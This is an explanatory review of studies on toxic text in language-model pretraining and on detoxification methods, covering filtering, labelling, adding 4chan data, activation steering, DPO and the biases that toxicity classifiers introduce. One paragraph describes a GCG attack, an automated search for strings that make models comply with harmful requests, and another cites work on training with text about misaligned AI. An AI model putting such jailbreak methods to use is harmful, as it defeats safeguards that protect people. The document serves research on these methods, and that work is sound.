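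The released data contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, for privacy and licensing reasons. To read a scored comment, researchers have to find it in the original dataset, and some social media posts may no longer be available. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models themselves, which would let researchers score new text and check old results on their own computers.

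## What have pretraining experiments concluded about toxic text?

To find out what toxic text does to a model, researchers pretrain several models on corpora that contain different amounts of it. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, some of them to test the effects of the data's age or sources. For the toxicity tests, they scored the documents in two English corpora with Perspective and removed those above a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 down to 0.3. The corpora were C4, without Google's word-list filter, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, web pages and code. The researchers also tested the word list itself and an "inverse filter", which removed the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores.

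### Filtering helps and filtering hurts

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic generation straight after pretraining. Each model continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and sentences mentioning a gender, race or religion, and continuations that scored 0.5 or more on Perspective counted as toxic. To measure toxicity identification, they fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to recognise toxic statements in four labelled test sets. They also tested question answering. The table shows the percentage change compared with a model trained on all of C4.

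| Filter | Data kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (removes the least toxic) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Perspective above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Perspective above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Perspective above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Perspective above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Perspective above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
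| Word list | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | – |

Filtering reduces toxic generation but worsens the results in the last two columns, so whether a developer concludes that it helps depends on which measure they look at. The reduction in toxic generation is much larger than the losses in percentage terms, but the percentages are not comparable. A 5% loss in toxicity identification might matter more to a company building a moderation tool than a 50% fall in toxic continuations.

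Perspective did most of the filtering and also measured the benefit, though not the drawbacks, so the benefit may look too large. The word list offers a partial check because it flags documents differently. On the Pile, it removed 29% of the data and reduced toxic generation by 28%. Interpolating between the results for thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3 suggests that a Perspective filter that removed as much data would have reduced toxic generation by about 29%. On C4, the same calculation gives about 32% for Perspective, compared with 26% for the word list. Most of the reduction therefore doesn't depend on using the same tool to filter and grade, although word lists and Perspective probably share some errors, such as flagging friendly swearing.

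How much filtering weakens toxicity identification depends heavily on the test set. With the strictest filter on C4, the AUC (the chance that a toxic text scores higher than a harmless one) fell only from 91.1% to 90.2% on ToxiGen. On the hardest round of DynaHate, a collection of hate speech written to fool classifiers, it fell from 84.2% to 75.6%. A study that used only ToxiGen would have found almost no decline. The large drop on DynaHate may be partly specific to C4, since the same threshold on the Pile reduced the DynaHate score by only 2.8 points.

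Longpre and colleagues could run only one round of experiments, so small differences in their results are uncertain. They report scores for a model trained on all of C4 in both their toxicity and their quality experiments, and the two sets of scores differ by up to 1.9 points. The inverse filter improves identification on Social Bias Frames, a dataset of offensive posts, by 2.0 points when the baseline comes from the toxicity experiments, but by 0.1 when it comes from the quality experiments. The average gain over the four test sets is about 1.5% with either baseline, but it comes from different tests.

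The loss in question answering could be due to having less data, as the researchers acknowledge. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because the inverse filter also removed data and performance improved. A quality filter that removed 27% of C4 also raised question-answering scores, by 1.2%, but it increased toxic generation by 11%. Removing books from the Pile reduced toxic generation by 6% and question-answering performance by 2.7%, while removing Wikipedia, only 2% of the data, increased toxic generation by 4%. A developer can therefore change a model's toxicity score considerably without using a toxicity filter.

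Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers prioritize toxicity identification during pretraining, because later methods can reduce toxic output. They did not test this advice, since they measured toxic generation only before post-training.

### Labelling toxic text instead of removing it

A developer can also keep toxic text and mark it. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) split a corpus into 2,000-token samples and scored each with Perspective. About 4% scored 0.5 or more. Their more successful method, INST, added a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before most of the samples scoring below 0.1, and a corresponding warning before most of the toxic ones. The researchers then put the non-toxic label before the prompts they gave the trained model to continue.

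On average across four small models, INST reduced the toxicity probability (the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25) by 61%, while replacing the toxic samples with non-toxic ones reduced it by 17%. Without the label in the prompt, INST's reduction was 54 percentage points smaller. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, INST reduced the toxicity probability by 70% and replacement reduced it by 20%.

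Filtering has not always made models worse at recognising toxicity. Replacing toxic samples improved detection of offensive and insulting text by 2.5%. In a separate test with one small model, removing toxic documents without replacing them worsened detection by 8%. The researchers attribute the better result partly to keeping the amount of data constant. But the second filter removed only 2.5% of documents, which seems too few to explain an 8% loss, so chance or filtering whole documents instead of samples may also have contributed.

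Prabhumoye and colleagues used Perspective both to label the samples and to evaluate the results. They thought it could score texts far longer than 501 characters, but if that limit already applied, each label reflected only the opening of a sample of perhaps 1,500 words.

### Why toxic data might make a model easier to control

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* and argue for adding toxic text without labels. They accept that this makes the pretrained model more toxic, but claim that it also gives the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, making toxicity easier to suppress in post-training.

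The argument starts from how a model stores concepts. While processing text, it produces lists of numbers called activations, and researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. A model needs to represent more concepts, or features, than the space has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. This is known as superposition. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature $i$ as its greatest overlap with any other feature:

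$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1. A feature's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. Three features in a plane, at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°, each have an entanglement of 0.5. If the second and third move to 80° and 100°, the first feature's entanglement falls to 0.17, but the other two rise to 0.94. One concept can therefore become easier to isolate while others become harder to isolate.

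Entanglement matters for activation steering, which shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction during generation. Shifting them by an amount $\alpha$ away from toxicity also shifts them by $\alpha\,(v_{\text{tox}}\cdot v_j)$ along the direction of every other feature $j$. A shift of 10 units moves the closest other feature by 9 units if toxicity has an entanglement of 0.9, but by only 2 units if the entanglement is 0.2, so the model should lose less of its other abilities when entanglement is low.

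Li and colleagues tested whether rare features are more entangled by training tiny models on artificial data. Three sources each produced four distinct sequences from the same four symbols, which gave 12 features, and the models had only four dimensions to represent them. With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, the largest entanglement cannot be lower than

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}},$$

which is 0.43 in this case. The researchers made one source rarer than the others and trained ten models on each version of the data. The features of the rare source started out more entangled than the rest. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other features, about 0.8.

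This supports the idea that a model needs enough examples of a concept to learn a distinct direction for it. By analogy, a corpus such as C4 contains little toxic text, so a language model's direction for toxicity may overlap with those for common, unrelated concepts. But the artificial sequences were all of the same kind, whereas toxic text differs from other text in vocabulary, topic and style, and a model could learn a distinct direction for any of these instead of for toxicity.

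### Adding 4chan to C4

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every version received the same amount of C4, plus enough posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. The total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models with different random starting points for each mixture. They kept the amount of C4 constant so that no model could do worse because it had seen less clean text.

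General ability hardly changed. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, rose from 31.2% without 4chan to 32.8% with 20% and fell back to 31.4% with 25%. The models got steadily better at judging whether ToxiGen statements were toxic as the share of 4chan rose. Longpre and colleagues had found almost no effect on ToxiGen, perhaps because they fine-tuned their models on it first, which could have taught the models what their pretraining data lacked. Li and colleagues, by contrast, gave their models only four examples in the prompt.

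To look for a clearer representation of toxicity, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a text is toxic. They trained one for each attention head, a component that combines information from different parts of a text, using 8,960 ToxiGen statements. The average probe was about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the model trained on none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The model trained on 4chan data also had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate, which matters more for steering.

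The probe results are weaker evidence than the toy experiment because probe accuracy doesn't measure entanglement. A probe can separate toxic from harmless statements very well even if its direction also separates, say, political from non-political ones. Li and colleagues calculated entanglement only in the toy models, where they knew all the features.

In another test, the researchers used probes trained on Jigsaw's comment data to list the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the model trained with 4chan data. The clean model's list includes "hate" and "fool" but also "Gay", and the other list includes "stupid" and "worst" but also "Jew" and "Jews". The probes may therefore have partly found the same spurious link between identity words and toxicity that toxicity classifiers learn. If so, steering away from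 "toxicity" could also make a model less likely to mention these groups, and Perspective would probably give its output lower toxicity scores as a result.

### Easier to steer, but by how much?

Li and colleagues steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads, at three strengths. They also tried a prompt that asked for respectful text, supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour the better one. They sampled 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and scored the output from 0 to 100 with Perspective. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on data that was 10% 4chan. Lower is better in every column, including loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text.

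| Treatment | C4 only: ToxiGen | C4 only: RTP | C4 only: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Respectful prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
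| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts, but each treatment reversed the order. With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, then increased but stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues say they have given a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic data, but also advise developers to find the best share of such data by experiment.

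The size of the advantage depends on the prompts. With weak steering, the model with 4chan scored 20 points lower than the clean model on ToxiGen prompts but less than 5 points lower on RealToxicityPrompts, possibly because the researchers built their probes from ToxiGen statements. If they used the same probes to choose the heads and directions for steering, the method was better suited to prompts from that dataset.

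Strong steering also damaged the model, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, therefore rose from about 14 to 25. Garbled or evasive text usually contains few recognisable insults, so some of the fall to 2.6 on ToxiGen may reflect poorer writing instead of better behaviour. Li and colleagues did not have people read the output, so the size of this effect is unknown.

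It is fairer to compare the two models where they have lost about the same amount of general ability. On RealToxicityPrompts, the model with 4chan scored 14.3 under medium steering, at a loss of 2.85. Interpolating between the clean model's results for medium and strong steering gives about 14.7 at the same loss, so the model with 4chan has almost no advantage. On ToxiGen, the same calculation gives 8.2 for the model with 4chan and about 21 for the clean one, so a large advantage remains.

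The losses also fit poorly with the theory. If toxicity is less entangled in the model trained with 4chan data, steering should damage its other abilities less. Weak steering raised the loss of both models by 0.03, but strong steering raised it by 0.61 for the model with 4chan and only 0.28 for the clean model. This doesn't refute the theory, since the same nominal strength may shift one model's activations further than the other's. But the evidence for easier control comes from lower toxicity scores rather than fewer side effects.

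### What preference training adds

The DPO results answer several of these objections. After DPO, the model trained with 10% 4chan data scored 11 points lower than the clean model on ToxiGen prompts and 17 points lower on RealToxicityPrompts. Its loss was only 0.02 higher, so broken text is unlikely to explain the lower scores. DPO also uses no probes, and the advantage was larger on RealToxicityPrompts, which is unrelated to the probes. After supervised fine-tuning, the 10% model also scored lower than the clean model, but by only about 2 points on each set of prompts.

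The best share of 4chan data varied a little with the method and the prompts. After DPO, the model trained with 10% 4chan data had the lowest score on RealToxicityPrompts (13.0), and the model trained with 15% had the lowest on ToxiGen (26.9). At 20%, both scores were higher than these but still well below the clean model's, so the benefit does not depend on one exact mixture.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, an automated method that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the clean model and 82% for the model with 10% 4chan. With strong steering, those rates were 46% and 38.5%. This test is a useful addition because it does not depend on a toxicity score. But with strong steering the two models differed by 15 requests, and that strength did the most damage to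 the model's predictions. A model that writes less coherently will also be worse at giving harmful instructions.

All the toxicity scores, including those after DPO, come from Perspective, which tends to miss the implicit hate that many ToxiGen prompts invite. If post-training taught the model trained with 4chan data to avoid slurs but keep disparaging the same groups, its score would fall almost as much as if it had stopped disparaging them. A second judge that handles implicit hate better, or ratings of a few hundred continuations by members of those groups, could distinguish these outcomes.

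### Toxicity or forum style?

DPO also cannot show which property of the 4chan posts made the difference. Li and colleagues define toxic data by its source, treating C4 as almost entirely clean and 4chan as almost entirely toxic, but the two differ in many other ways. Forum posts are short, informal and full of slang, and reply to one another. Posts on this board are mostly about politics and often mention ethnic and religious groups, which are also the subject of the ToxiGen prompts.

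An experiment that separated toxicity from these other properties would need the two mixtures missing from this one:

| | Little toxic text | Much toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | C4 (tested) | C4 with added toxic web pages (not tested) |
| Forum posts | C4 with posts from a well-moderated political forum (not tested) | C4 with 4chan posts (tested) |

If toxicity is what makes a model easier to control, both mixtures on the right should do better after post-training than both on the left. If forum style is responsible, the well-moderated forum should help as much as 4chan. The effects could also combine. For example, toxic text might help only when it looks different enough from ordinary pages for the model to distinguish the two.

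This last possibility would explain the DPO results fairly well, though nobody has tested it. A model trained on C4 and 4chan can learn to associate insults with one kind of writing and careful prose with another. DPO rewards careful answers, so it may push the model away from forum writing as a whole, including its insults. In C4 alone, the few insults appear within ordinary web pages, so a shift towards careful prose would remove fewer of them from the model's output. If this explanation is right, a developer would gain little by restoring the toxic pages that a filter had removed from a web crawl, though many readers might take the study to recommend doing so.

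Longpre and colleagues come closer to isolating toxicity, since they varied the amount of toxic text their models received from a single corpus. But they did not apply steering or preference training. Combining their filtered corpora with the post-training methods that Li and colleagues used would at least partly fill the top right cell of the table.

The amount of training text is another uncontrolled difference. The models with 4chan data were trained on more tokens in total, and the comparison at equal token counts measured MMLU but not toxicity. An extra 10% of text is unlikely to produce a 17-point difference by itself, but adding the same number of C4 tokens to the clean model's training data would have ruled out that explanation.

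### Later experiments

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on the claim, but none adds raw toxic text to a larger model's training data and repeats the comparison. The closest support comes from work on harmful content more broadly. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used language models to rate web pages for safety. They rewrote unsafe pages with explanations of what was wrong, turned the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and inserted a warning tag into harmful text. Together, these measures reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4%.

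Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same materials to train 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Some models received the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from the start, and others only after 20% or 60% of training. With ordinary text generation, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe at the end of pretraining, which the researchers connect to the findings of Li and colleagues. Introducing the materials earlier also made it easier for a probe to separate safe from unsafe text, especially when the materials included the warning tags.

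These results do not depend on Perspective, because the researchers graded answers with the judge from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and another language model rated the training data. The results therefore support the general idea that a model benefits from learning what harmful content looks like. They don't show that raw toxic text helps, because most of the harmful material came with an explanation, a refusal or a tag. The models trained only on safe text were also the only ones whose pretraining data contained no refusals, which may be enough to explain why they complied more often.

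In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) found support for filtering toxic text. They trained small models that fill in missing words, using a corpus of about 100 million words that includes children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Two classifiers, one of them Detoxify, marked 3.4% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. Removing these sentences significantly reduced the models' preference for stereotypical over anti-stereotypical sentences, but slightly harmed their performance on language tests. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance as much but did not reduce the bias as much.

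The 4chan experiment lacks this kind of control, which separates the effect of toxicity from that of corpus size. However, Detoxify tends to flag sentences with identity words, so the removed sentences probably mentioned social groups more often than the random ones did. A model trained on fewer sentences about a group has fewer chances to learn stereotypes about it, whether or not those sentences are hostile. Removing harmless sentences that mention the same groups would test this explanation.

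Trhlik and colleagues also had a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences instead of deleting them. Performance improved slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting introduced the larger model's own biases. Rewriting looks more effective when judged by a toxicity score. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method that locates toxic passages in a corpus and rewrites them while preserving their meaning. The method reduced the toxicity probability of GPT2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, from 0.42 to 0.18. The two studies used different models and methods, so their results don't contradict each other, but a developer could reach opposite conclusions about rewriting depending on whether the test measured stereotypes or toxicity.

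Neither study directly contradicts Li and colleagues, because neither tests whether post-training works better on models that have seen toxic text. Evidence on other kinds of bad data, however, suggests the opposite of their finding. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), training on synthetic text about misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, made models less aligned, while text about well-behaved systems made them more aligned. Post-training did not simply correct these differences, and in several settings it made misalignment slightly worse. Findings about insults may therefore not apply to other unwanted content.

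Some researchers have also begun to include checks that make such comparisons more convincing. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that received either 500 million tokens of safety data or the same amount of ordinary web text late in pretraining, followed by identical post-training. The safety data came from a collection of only 219 million tokens, so the models saw much of it more than once. To test whether this repetition explained the benefit, the study also trained models on a single pass through the collection. It repeated the post-training with three random starting points. On unsafe prompts from the XSTest benchmark, the score for erosion of safe behaviour was 51.2 with web text, 35.7 with all 500 million tokens of safety data and 35.3 with one pass, so repetition did not appear to explain the benefit on that test.

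It is harder to predict whether the 4chan result carries over to large models. A wider model has more dimensions in which to keep concepts apart, so toxicity may be less entangled with other concepts. Large corpora also contain a lot of toxic text even when its share is small. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens that is 0.1% toxic would contain 10 billion toxic tokens, whereas the models by Li and colleagues saw roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan when it made up 10% of their data. If a model needs a certain number of examples to form a clear concept, developers of large models may already have enough toxic text after moderate filtering, but they may not if the share of the data matters instead, as in the toy experiment.

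## Does detoxification reduce harm or only the score?

A developer can still try to detoxify a model after pretraining it on toxic text. The main methods optimise different proxies for harm, such as a classifier's score or a rater's preference between two answers.

### What each method optimises

The simplest detoxification method is to continue pretraining the model on text that a classifier has scored as non-toxic. The model still learns to predict the next token, so it becomes less likely to write whatever the classifier filtered out, whether or not that text was toxic.

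Other methods leave the model's parameters alone and steer its word choice as it writes. PPLM, short for "plug and play language models", attaches a toxicity classifier to the model's activations and adjusts them at every step to lower the predicted toxicity. DExperts uses an expert model trained on non-toxic comments and an anti-expert trained on toxic ones. In the version that Surana and colleagues tested, the probability of the next token $x_t$, given the text so far, is

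$$P(x_t)\propto P_{\text{base}}(x_t)\left(\frac{P_{\text{expert}}(x_t)}{P_{\text{anti}}(x_t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of detoxification. Suppose the anti-expert gives the word "gay" four times the probability that the expert does, because insults about gay people are common in the toxic comments. At $\alpha = 1.5$, which Surana and colleagues used, DExperts divides the word's weight by $4^{1.5}$, or 8, and at $\alpha = 3$ by 64. Stronger detoxification therefore magnifies any spurious correlation in the comments.

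Preference training starts from people's comparisons between answers. In one version, a reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both optimise for the raters' overall preferences, which cover much more than toxicity.

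### Early results on GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues compared several detoxification methods on GPT-2 in 2020. In one, they continued its pretraining on non-toxic web pages, and in another, on pages each labeled toxic or non-toxic. They also tried PPLM and two simpler ways of changing word choice. The table gives the toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more on Perspective.

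| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Further training on labelled text | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Boosting words typical of non-toxic text | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Banning listed swearwords and slurs | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| PPLM | 0.49 | 0.17 |

PPLM has the lowest scores, but it was also given fewer chances to produce a toxic continuation. It needed 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, so the researchers sampled only 10 per prompt, compared with 25 for the other methods. If every continuation of a non-toxic prompt were equally likely to be toxic, PPLM's 0.17 probability of at least one toxic continuation in 10 would rise to 0.37 in 25, which is higher than the 0.23 for further training. Prompts differ in how likely they are to lead to toxic text, so the true correction is smaller, but the ranking of the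 two best methods is uncertain.

### What people thought of the output

These results depend entirely on Perspective. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) added human ratings in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on either all of C4 or C4 without the documents that scored above a Perspective threshold. They also tested PPLM and an output filter, which generates up to four continuations and returns the first that a separate classifier scores as very low in toxicity, or the lowest-scoring one if none scores low enough.

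At least three annotators rated each of 300 continuations per method. The last column gives the rank correlation between their ratings and Perspective's scores.

| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Data filter at 0.2 (keeps 85% of documents) | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
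| Data filter at 0.1 (keeps 57%) | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Data filter at 0.05 (keeps 22%) | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Data filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| All three methods | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The average human toxicity rating fell along with the average Perspective score, and the methods ranked in nearly the same order on both. This is the best evidence that a large reduction in the score usually reflects a real reduction in toxicity. It doesn't extend to harms outside Perspective's definition of toxicity, because the annotators followed an adapted version of Perspective's instructions.

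The scores were much less reliable for the few continuations still rated as toxic. Annotators considered far fewer of those scoring above 0.75 toxic than would be expected from their scores, and after strong detoxification most were false alarms. Many mentioned an identity. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's continuations scoring above 0.5, but in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest data filter. For "muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

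The share of false alarms can rise even as a model becomes much less toxic. Suppose Perspective flags 1,000 continuations, of which 900 are toxic and 100 are harmless mentions of gay people. If detoxification removes 95% of the toxic ones and half of the harmless ones, 45 toxic and 50 harmless ones remain, and the share of false alarms has risen from 10% to 53%. A developer could now cut the remaining flags by about half just by stopping the model from mentioning gay people, so scores this low are a poor basis for choosing between two data mixtures.

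Comparing dialects by Perspective score was also misleading. When Welbl and colleagues prompted the strictly filtered model with tweets, its toxicity probability was 0.22 after tweets in African American English and 0.14 after tweets in white-aligned English. Annotators rated the continuations' toxicity at 0.02 and 0.04 on average, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 continuations per dialect.

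### Optimising against a classifier

A method that lowers a classifier's score removes the text that the classifier flags, so any harm that remains is increasingly the kind it misses. For example, if a filter makes a model retry a provocative prompt until its answer scores below 0.5, the answer that passes may still be harmful in ways the classifier doesn't detect.

| Answer | Harmful? | Score | Share before | Share after |
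|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open insult | yes | 0.9 | 40% | 0% |
| Politely worded contempt | yes | 0.1 | 20% | 50% |
| Harmless reply in a dialect | no | 0.6 | 20% | 0% |
| Harmless reply in standard English | no | 0.1 | 20% | 50% |

The share of flagged answers falls from 60% to zero, but the share of harmful answers falls only from 60% to 50%. Polite contempt becomes more common and the dialect disappears. In practice, open abuse probably makes up more of the harmful text these models write than it does in this example, so harm would fall further.

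The score that a detoxification method optimises can be nearly the same as the score used to report its success. The method in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) slightly alters the numbers that represent a prompt, scores the resulting continuations with Perspective, and keeps adjusting the numbers in the direction that lowers the score until it drops below 0.5. For the large version of GPT-2, the share of difficult prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5 fell from 63.9% to 0.3%, the lowest of any method tested. DeStein, an older method, left that share at 6.2% but had a lower average maximum score (0.116 compared with 0.156). The new method therefore did better than DeStein only on the toxicity metric that shares its stopping threshold, although DeStein's text was also less fluent.

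Saglam and Kalogerias then rescored the continuations with Detoxify. The original model scored about as high on Detoxify as on Perspective (0.591), and their method's average maximum score was 0.114, so most of the reduction remained. At similar fluency, however, their method scored 25% lower than a rival method called RAD on Perspective but only 6% lower on Detoxify. Rescoring with Detoxify is also a lenient check, because Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw, which developed Perspective.

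A classifier may rate text as safe even when it doesn't answer the request. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that change a model's parameters to replace a harmful answer with a safe one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model used as the judge, classified nearly all answers from the edited models as safe. But several of these models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, wrote almost nothing except repeated words, such as "Car. Car. Car. Car" in reply to a request for help with hacking a cash machine. Stronger edits produced fewer unsafe answers but more repetition. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since Qwen2-7B became safer under one editing method without noticeable repetition. Dong and colleagues recommend counting both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures. Doing so would also be a useful check on the strongly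 steered models trained with 4chan data.

### Which judges do recent papers use?

Perspective remained a common choice in 2026. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) counts outputs scoring above 50% on Perspective as toxic, and also reports the highest score in the whole test and the average of the top 50. Welbl and colleagues' results suggest that the last two metrics are especially prone to false alarms, since they depend only on the highest-scoring outputs. *Detoxification for LLM* also uses toxicity scores as its core metrics, along with tests of language modelling and performance on other tasks.

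Some papers include human ratings. For *CausalDetox* (2026), raters judged the toxicity and fluency of 60 outputs in random order without knowing which model had written them. Their instructions covered language that demeans a group as well as slurs and threats, so they could mark polite contempt as toxic. Rating fluency separately exposes models that avoid toxicity by writing nonsense. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) calls manual judgements "key" and says raters are usually asked about toxicity, preserved meaning and fluency. These questions can show whether a model has become worse at handling a dialect only if the researchers include prompts in that dialect.

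### Perplexity and the cost to dialect speakers

Researchers can measure part of that cost with perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the loss per token. Suppose a model gives the four words of "she at the library" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, for a perplexity of 2.8. If detoxification lowers the probability of "at" to 0.01, because the model now expects "is" after "she", the perplexity rises to 6.3. A toxicity score would not reflect this change, since the sentence is harmless and the model may never write it.

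Perplexity usually differs between dialects even before detoxification, partly because some dialects are rarer in the training data. Welbl and colleagues' original model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on tweets in white-aligned English (perplexities of about 252 and 118). An evaluation of detoxification therefore needs to measure whether the gap widens. Data filtering widened it, raising the loss on both sets of tweets but more on those in African American English.

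Filtering also affected how well the models predicted text about marginalised groups. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well (losses of 3.412 and 3.414), but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women than on those about men. Of the ethnic groups tested, Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it, so detoxification can create a new disparity.

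The strictest filter kept only the 22% of documents that scored below 0.05. Welbl and colleagues describe a much higher threshold, 0.7 to 0.9, as advisable for content moderation. On evaluation documents that Perspective scored below 0.1, the loss rose by 0.17, which raises perplexity by 19%. On documents scoring 0.5 or more, it rose by 0.9, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.5. Some of the harm to rare dialects may come from having less data of every kind. Training on a random 22% of C4 would have separated this effect from the effect of filtering for toxicity.

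In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested methods that start from a pretrained model, so the size of the pretraining corpus can't explain their results. They applied PPLM, GeDi, an output filter and further training on non-toxic comments to GPT-2 medium. GeDi steers word choice with a second, smaller model, much as DExperts does. They measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African American English, on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, and on 1,000 tweets that mention minority identities.

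Perplexity rose on all three sets, but more on the dialect and the tweets with identity mentions. With PPLM, it grew by a factor of 2.1 on white-aligned English and 4.3 on the tweets with identity mentions. The 4.3 may be too low, because the researchers used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from that set, which probably also removed some harmless ones that classifiers tend to misjudge.

Stronger detoxification widened the gap between GPT-2's perplexity on African American English and its perplexity on white-aligned English. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English, and this ratio rose to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues increased the strength of GeDi. The highest ratio comes from an extreme setting, but the pattern matches the formula for DExperts, in which a higher strength raises any penalty on dialect words to a higher power.

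Output filtering can't change perplexity in this test, because it acts only after the model has written something. More generally, Welbl and colleagues proved that a small change in loss does not rule out serious bias. If an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, it raises the loss per token on an $n$-token text by at most $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$. A filter that rejects 99% of texts about women would add at most 0.046 to the loss per token on a 100-token text, even though the model would almost stop writing about women.

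Xu and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers compare the detoxified models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. Every method made the output less toxic, which supports Welbl and colleagues' finding that much of the reduction is real. But continuations were consistently worse in topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in African American English than when it was in white-aligned English. Workers preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often when the prompt was in African American English. GeDi continued one such prompt, about a man disrespecting a woman, with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

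Welbl and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, found almost no loss of quality. The prompts in that study came from ordinary web pages rather than dialect tweets, and the researchers had discarded PPLM's most repetitive output before the annotators saw it. Detoxification can therefore appear more or less damaging to a model's writing depending on the prompts and on which outputs researchers evaluate.

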